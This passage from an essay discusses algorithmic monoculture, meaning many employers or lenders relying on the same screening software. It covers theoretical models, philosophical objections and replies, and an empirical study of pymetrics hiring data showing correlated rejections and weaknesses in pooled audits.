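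Such tests check a model's answers, which may reveal little about how it reached them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) steered models towards the decision policies of different organisations. In one field, models made a similar share of correct decisions even though they followed a policy to very different degrees. A charity that lends according to need and a bank that lends according to income might likewise agree about most borrowers. A model that had learned the bank's rule would then seem to suit the charity until it assessed a borrower on whom the two rules disagreed.

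Some questions should get one answer. Nobody benefits if a model gets the safe dose of paracetamol wrong as often as the public does. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 35,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots and found that a quarter had a single correct answer. Strong optimisation is useful for these requests because it makes mistakes rare. Some moral questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, may also have a single correct answer. Berlin could agree, since he was not a relativist.

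*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defends pluralistic alignment using Isaiah Berlin's claim that some human values have no common measure. If he is right, a developer needs to know which questions involve such values and which have an answer that some people get wrong. People also disagree about which questions belong in which group, most of all over religion and sexual morality. A single reward score can't settle that disagreement, because a 60–40 vote produces the same score in both cases.

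### Five employers and one program

A rejected job applicant gets a second chance from another employer only if that employer judges her afresh. Suppose each of five employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If all five use the same program and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%. Out of 100,000 good applicants, all five employers would reject 32 in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

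In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), Cathy O'Neil describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected for one job after another. He eventually learned that all the employers were using the same test, which had apparently marked him down because of his mental health.

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. The usual worry is that everyone fails together when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can also do harm in normal conditions. In its model, two firms take turns in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate left. A firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate one that both can buy. Sometimes each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two would hire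 better people overall if both used their own. This is because, with independent rankings, one firm can spot a good candidate whom the other missed.

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to either firm. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors, both firms will choose the shared ranking. The two people they hire will together be worth 2.47 points on average, compared with 2.48 if both firms used their own rankings. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, like Ruth and Carl, but the loss is tiny, and it disappears if the shared ranking puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which works out the largest possible loss in a related model, also concludes that the risk to overall welfare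 does not seem grave.

### When is a shared mistake a wrong?

An applicant whom every employer rejects may have a complaint even if the average hire hardly changes. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman explained when she does in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). One employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason, such as their handwriting, does them no serious wrong if they can easily go elsewhere. When the same arbitrary rule operates across a whole sector, it shuts them out of an important part of life without a good reason. On this view, the scale of the exclusion makes it wrong, whether or not the people excluded belong to one race or sex.

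Creel has since argued that the people excluded could reasonably object to such a system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer of them. She would prefer each firm to add some randomness. Suppose the five employers in the example kept the shared program, but each passed a random quarter of its rejected applicants to a human recruiter. A good applicant's chance of reaching no recruiter would fall from 20% to under 5%.

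Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the fullest reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. (Raghavan also helped to develop the two-firm model.) They point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, however many algorithms the employers use. A firm that misses its first choice will hire the runner-up, so rejection by one firm needn't mean rejection by all. The contrast between 0.00032 and 0.2 assumes that employers take everybody they approve of, which would mean that independent errors create extra jobs. Hedden and Raghavan also think that getting past the software does an applicant little good if she still doesn't get the job.

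The reply is convincing about hiring when the number of jobs is fixed. It is weaker for loans, because a bank can lend to everyone who passes its test, so a shared mistake can reduce the number of people who get credit.

Using different algorithms also doesn't guarantee that different people are rejected each year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates Ann, Ben, Cat, and another ranks them Cat, Ben, Ann. The first firm hires Ann and the second hires Cat. The next year everyone's circumstances change and both rankings reverse, so the first firm hires Cat, the second hires Ann, and Ben is again without a job. Hedden and Raghavan use a case like this to argue that a shared ranking may respond better to change, since whoever is at the bottom this year can move up next year. This helps a rejected applicant only if the program takes account of what she has done since she was rejected.

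### What happened to three million applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) followed real applicants from one employer to another. Its data came from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers, and covered about 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to compare applicants' play with that of people already doing the work. The company did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers typically rejected those without further review.

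Among people who applied for four positions, the software rejected 10% for all four. Among those who applied for ten, it rejected 4% for all ten. If it had rejected 41.8% of applications for each position, independently of the other positions, these figures would have been about 3% and less than 0.02%. Rejection rates varied between positions, but the observed figures were also significantly higher than a baseline that allowed for this.

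Pymetrics stored the results of its games and reused them for 330 days. Fenwick and colleagues want this kind of expiry date for old classifications, but someone who played badly while ill would still take that result to every pymetrics employer for most of a year. In some cases, two companies used the same model, so a second application could not produce a different score.

Repeated rejection doesn't prove repeated error, because some applicants are better than others and even independent judges would often agree about them. The baseline doesn't account for this agreement. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there were no more clustered than expected by chance, but the economists had designed the applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences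 in quality to agree about. People who find a job also tend to stop applying, so those who apply ten times are not typical.

A simulation avoids the last of these problems. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics rerun the results of 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, so anyone rejected by one model still had a second chance with others. But applicants would have needed to try 25 models, chosen from those that similar people had applied to, before the chance of failing them all fell below one in a thousand. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

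### Checking one system instead of 156

Defenders of shared systems reply that one program is easier to check and correct than many separate recruiters. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to trace from the algorithm to the result when there is a single ranking. The simulation supports them, since nobody could expect consistent replies from 156 hiring departments asked to reconsider 939 people for every job. If an auditor finds a mistake in a shared program, one correction removes it everywhere.

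An audit can miss discrimination in individual positions if it pools their results. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all the company's applications and found no racial difference large enough to prompt an investigation under American guidelines, which treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the best group's as a warning sign. Overall, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants passed, well within that limit. Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found that the pass rate for Black applicants fell below the four-fifths threshold in about 11% of them. A program that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could also pass a pooled test.

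Auditors also need access to companies' data. Bommasani and colleagues could do their study because pymetrics agreed to share its data without a right to veto the results, and few companies have done the same. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of hiring software, but employers can largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

Correcting a hiring program helps future applicants but not those who have already missed a job. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that when a decision guided by AI goes wrong, institutions should acknowledge the alternatives it closed off and try to repair the damage. A shared system could make repair easier. If a company keeps its applicants' old results, it can run them through the corrected program, find everyone it wrongly rejected, and ask the employers to consider them again. Separate recruiters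 who made the same mistake would probably have no record of whom they had wrongly rejected.
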